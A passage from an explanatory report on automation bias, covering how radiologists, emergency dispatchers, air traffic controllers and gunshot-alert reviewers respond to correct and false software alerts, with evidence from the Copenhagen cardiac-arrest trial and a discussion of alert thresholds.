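Much of the recent medical evidence comes from studies of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

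| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. But the study compared their performance after right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so its errors may not resemble those of a real product.

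A study with real software found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Half the scans contained at least one spot that the software had wrongly marked as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The three inexperienced readers were certain that such a spot was harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

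The inexperienced readers also gained most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, although they cleared fewer healthy patients when using it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, likewise concludes from other research that correct alerts help junior doctors most and that wrong ones can also harm them most. A newly trained dispatcher may therefore benefit most from the alerts and also send the most needless responses.

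Experience seems to give much less protection against omission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious regions. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software.

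The readers reacted differently to false marks. On the 14 normal cases that the software had marked, they correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the software. Everyone read the cases alone first, so a second look may explain some of that improvement. It can't easily explain the drop on the missed cancers, where it should have helped too. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those cancers when readers used the software.

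The test had only ten readers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The software also missed far more cancers than it would in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. But rare failures can be harder to guard against, because a long run of correct results gives people little reason to keep looking.

### When people stop responding

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 study whose participants were mostly nurses, found that they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they rated them as less trustworthy. Many clinicians, however, rely too little on AI. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on themselves and little on AI. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, just as dispatchers are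 working in theirs when they question a caller.

Frequent false alarms are a separate reason people ignore alerts. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in 1995 that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. For example, if one alarm in four was real, they responded to about one in four.

Such matching makes little sense if the operator can't tell true alarms from false ones. In Copenhagen, acting on a random share of the alerts that contradicted dispatchers would still have led to about 28 needless responses for each arrest found. Dispatchers should act on all of these alerts if that ratio is acceptable and on none of them if it isn't.

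Most dispatchers would have learned from experience to ignore alerts, since they could have dismissed every one they disagreed with for sixteen months without being wrong. In the cases the trial counted, dispatchers missed only 22 arrests despite a visible alert, so at least 43 of the roughly 65 dispatchers missed none this way. If half of the 1,519 false alerts without a full response were visible and were spread evenly among dispatchers, each dispatcher correctly dismissed about a dozen.

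False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues studied nearly 500 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft were too close. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly. A controller can look at the radar picture and judge an alert almost at once. If quick checking kept them responding, false alerts should do less damage in a dispatch centre that gives dispatchers something specific to check.

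The Copenhagen trial could also show whether dispatchers made commission errors, but its report does not include the comparison. Blomberg and colleagues report 2,122 visible false alerts and 2,161 hidden ones. Visibility was assigned at random, so any excess of full responses in the visible group would be an effect of the alerts. The report gives only the combined rate of full responses to these calls, which was about two thirds. Dispatchers may have followed a fair number of false alerts even though they appeared to ignore the true ones.

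### What a blank screen means

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system: responding when it gives a warning and relaxing when it doesn't. How readily operators should respond depends on the share of alerts that are true, which is about one in five or six in Copenhagen. They can't use that figure to decide how far to relax, which depends on how often the system is silent when something is wrong.

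In Copenhagen, the software's published rates imply about 167 unflagged cardiac arrests among some 163,700 calls without an alert, or one in 980. That risk looks low, but most of those calls were never likely to be arrests. The absence of an alert matters in the few calls where the dispatcher already suspects an arrest, and its value as evidence in those calls depends on how much of the call the software has processed.

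On the 2014 recordings, half of the software's correct alerts came after more than 44 seconds, so at that point it had flagged only about 42% of all arrests. A blank screen at 44 seconds lowers the odds of an arrest by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 6.5 at the end of the call. A blank screen half a minute into a call should therefore give a dispatcher little reassurance, because at least half of the correct alerts come later.

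Dispatchers would probably do limited harm if they dropped a suspicion of cardiac arrest whenever the software had raised no alert by the end of the call. If they had done this on the 2014 recordings, they would have missed 1.5% of the arrests they recognised.

The greater danger is that dispatchers ask fewer questions. The software works from the conversation, so if a dispatcher relaxes and never asks about breathing, the caller may never mention the gasps that would have triggered the alert. The dispatchers on the 2014 recordings had no software to rely on and asked their usual questions, so the 1.5% figure can't include this effect.

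The trial can't show whether dispatchers become less thorough when the screen stays blank, either. Half the alerts were hidden and a quarter of calls went unprocessed, and Blomberg and colleagues report that dispatchers did not know whether the software was running unless an alert appeared. A blank screen therefore lowered the odds of a cardiac arrest by a factor of only about 1.5, even at the end of a call, so dispatchers had good reason to disregard it. That changed when regular use began in autumn 2020, because the service no longer had a reason to hide alerts. Nobody has published a study of whether dispatchers have become less thorough since then.

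Kim and colleagues report that many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about what the software might overlook, because they assumed that the manufacturer had set it to miss very little.

Explaining alerts doesn't prevent omission errors, since there is no alert to explain. A note such as "breathing not checked" could help, but it would have to appear on every call, giving operators more to read on the 99% of calls that don't concern a cardiac arrest.

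### Moving the threshold

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts, but the software also flags fewer arrests. The table estimates this trade-off for the 169,049 calls in the trial. The middle row follows from the published rates. The other rows assume that the software's scores for arrests and for other calls form two bell curves of equal width, a common simplification that may not fit this detector. The last column shows what would happen if dispatchers had only the alert to rely on and responded to a share of alerts equal to the share that were true.

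| Threshold | Arrests flagged, out of 1,110 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Flagged arrests acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,021 (92%) | about 9,700 | 10% | about 100 |
| As in the trial | 944 (85%) | about 4,370 | 18% | about 170 |
| Higher | 777 (70%) | about 1,180 | 40% | about 310 |

Under these assumptions, dispatchers act on more cardiac arrests with the detector that misses the most than with any of the others. Real dispatchers also hear the caller and recognise most arrests without help, so the differences between detectors would be much smaller. But a lower threshold that performs better in tests on recordings could do worse in use if it leads dispatchers to ignore alerts.

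A higher threshold leaves 333 arrests unflagged instead of 167, which makes a blank screen less reliable. Yet dispatchers who find the alerts more believable may also trust a blank screen more. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms made people slower to respond to alarms and less willing to relax when there were none. Frequent false alerts might therefore keep dispatchers asking questions even when no alert appears.

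The breast screening researchers, by contrast, recommend choosing thresholds that minimize missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. Their advice is quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the study's publication in July 2026. They add that the number of marks should not rise, since cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none. Lowering the threshold alone always produces more marks, so meeting both goals requires better software.

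The advice also suits mammography better than emergency calls. A mammogram reader can inspect a marked region and dismiss it in seconds, whereas a dispatcher has to question a frightened caller to check an alert. The study also gave readers no chance to tire of false marks, as they might over months of ordinary work, when nearly all marks are false.

### Gunshot alerts in American cities

ShotSpotter, a system that many American police forces have used, gives reviewers about a minute to accept or reject software's classification of a sound. Microphones on buildings and lamp posts pick up loud bangs, and the software locates and classifies them. A company reviewer then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether to alert the police.

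Official audits have found that police can confirm few of the alerts that reviewers let through. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. New York City's Comptroller reported in 2024 that 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled were confirmed shootings. The rest were not all false, because someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness. For the same reason, reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, which makes it hard for them to improve.

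The audits cover only the alerts that reached the police, so they don't show whether reviewers followed the software too readily. Court filings from a Chicago murder case describe a reviewer who overrode the software, changing its label for a sound from firework to gunshot. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 for lack of evidence, and no court decided which label was right.

Chicago's inspector general also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in a neighbourhood as part of their grounds for stopping or searching people there. An alert that officers could not confirm at the time could influence what they did weeks later. Past alerts could similarly influence dispatchers if they came to expect arrests, or false alerts, from certain addresses or kinds of caller.

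### Which error to expect

The evidence supports some rough expectations, although most of it comes from studies of cockpits and scan reading. Operators need a different kind of help in each condition in the table.

| Condition | Error to expect | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false | Ignoring true alerts | A few of the caller's words that the dispatcher can check quickly |
| Alerts are nearly always right | Following the rare wrong alert, and missing what the software does not flag | Highlights that expose a misheard word, and a sign when the software has not analysed a call |
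| The operator is new | Following wrong alerts | Practice on false alerts with convincing highlights |
| The operator is experienced | Ignoring true alerts and missing unflagged cases | Examples of arrests that experienced colleagues missed, with and without an alert |
| The operator is busy with other tasks | Missing unflagged cases | Fixed questions on every call, since a longer explanation adds to the load |

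These conditions can lead to opposite errors. A Copenhagen dispatcher is usually experienced, gets mostly false alerts and has a caller to attend to. This suggests that dispatchers will ignore alerts, as the trial team suspected, and will question callers less thoroughly if the alerts ever become reliable enough to trust. A new recruit may instead rely on the alerts too much, so telling all staff to "trust the software more" would be a mistake.

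Fear of blame can also affect whether operators follow alerts. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study felt compelled to order follow-up scans for marks they did not believe in, because of possible legal consequences. One added that referring doctors become uneasy when the software has marked something, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Dispatchers in Oslo also sent ambulances they considered unnecessary, to protect themselves from complaints. A service that criticised needless ambulances would push dispatchers to send fewer. An explanation would do little against either pressure, because dispatchers may already know what the evidence supports and still choose the safer course for themselves.

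Making people answerable for their decisions is a popular remedy for automation bias. Dratsch recommends it in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, along with showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system arrives at it. But when Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. A service can't produce that attitude by announcing that it will review decisions, but it might come closer by regularly telling dispatchers how their calls ended, including those where they were right to ignore an alert.
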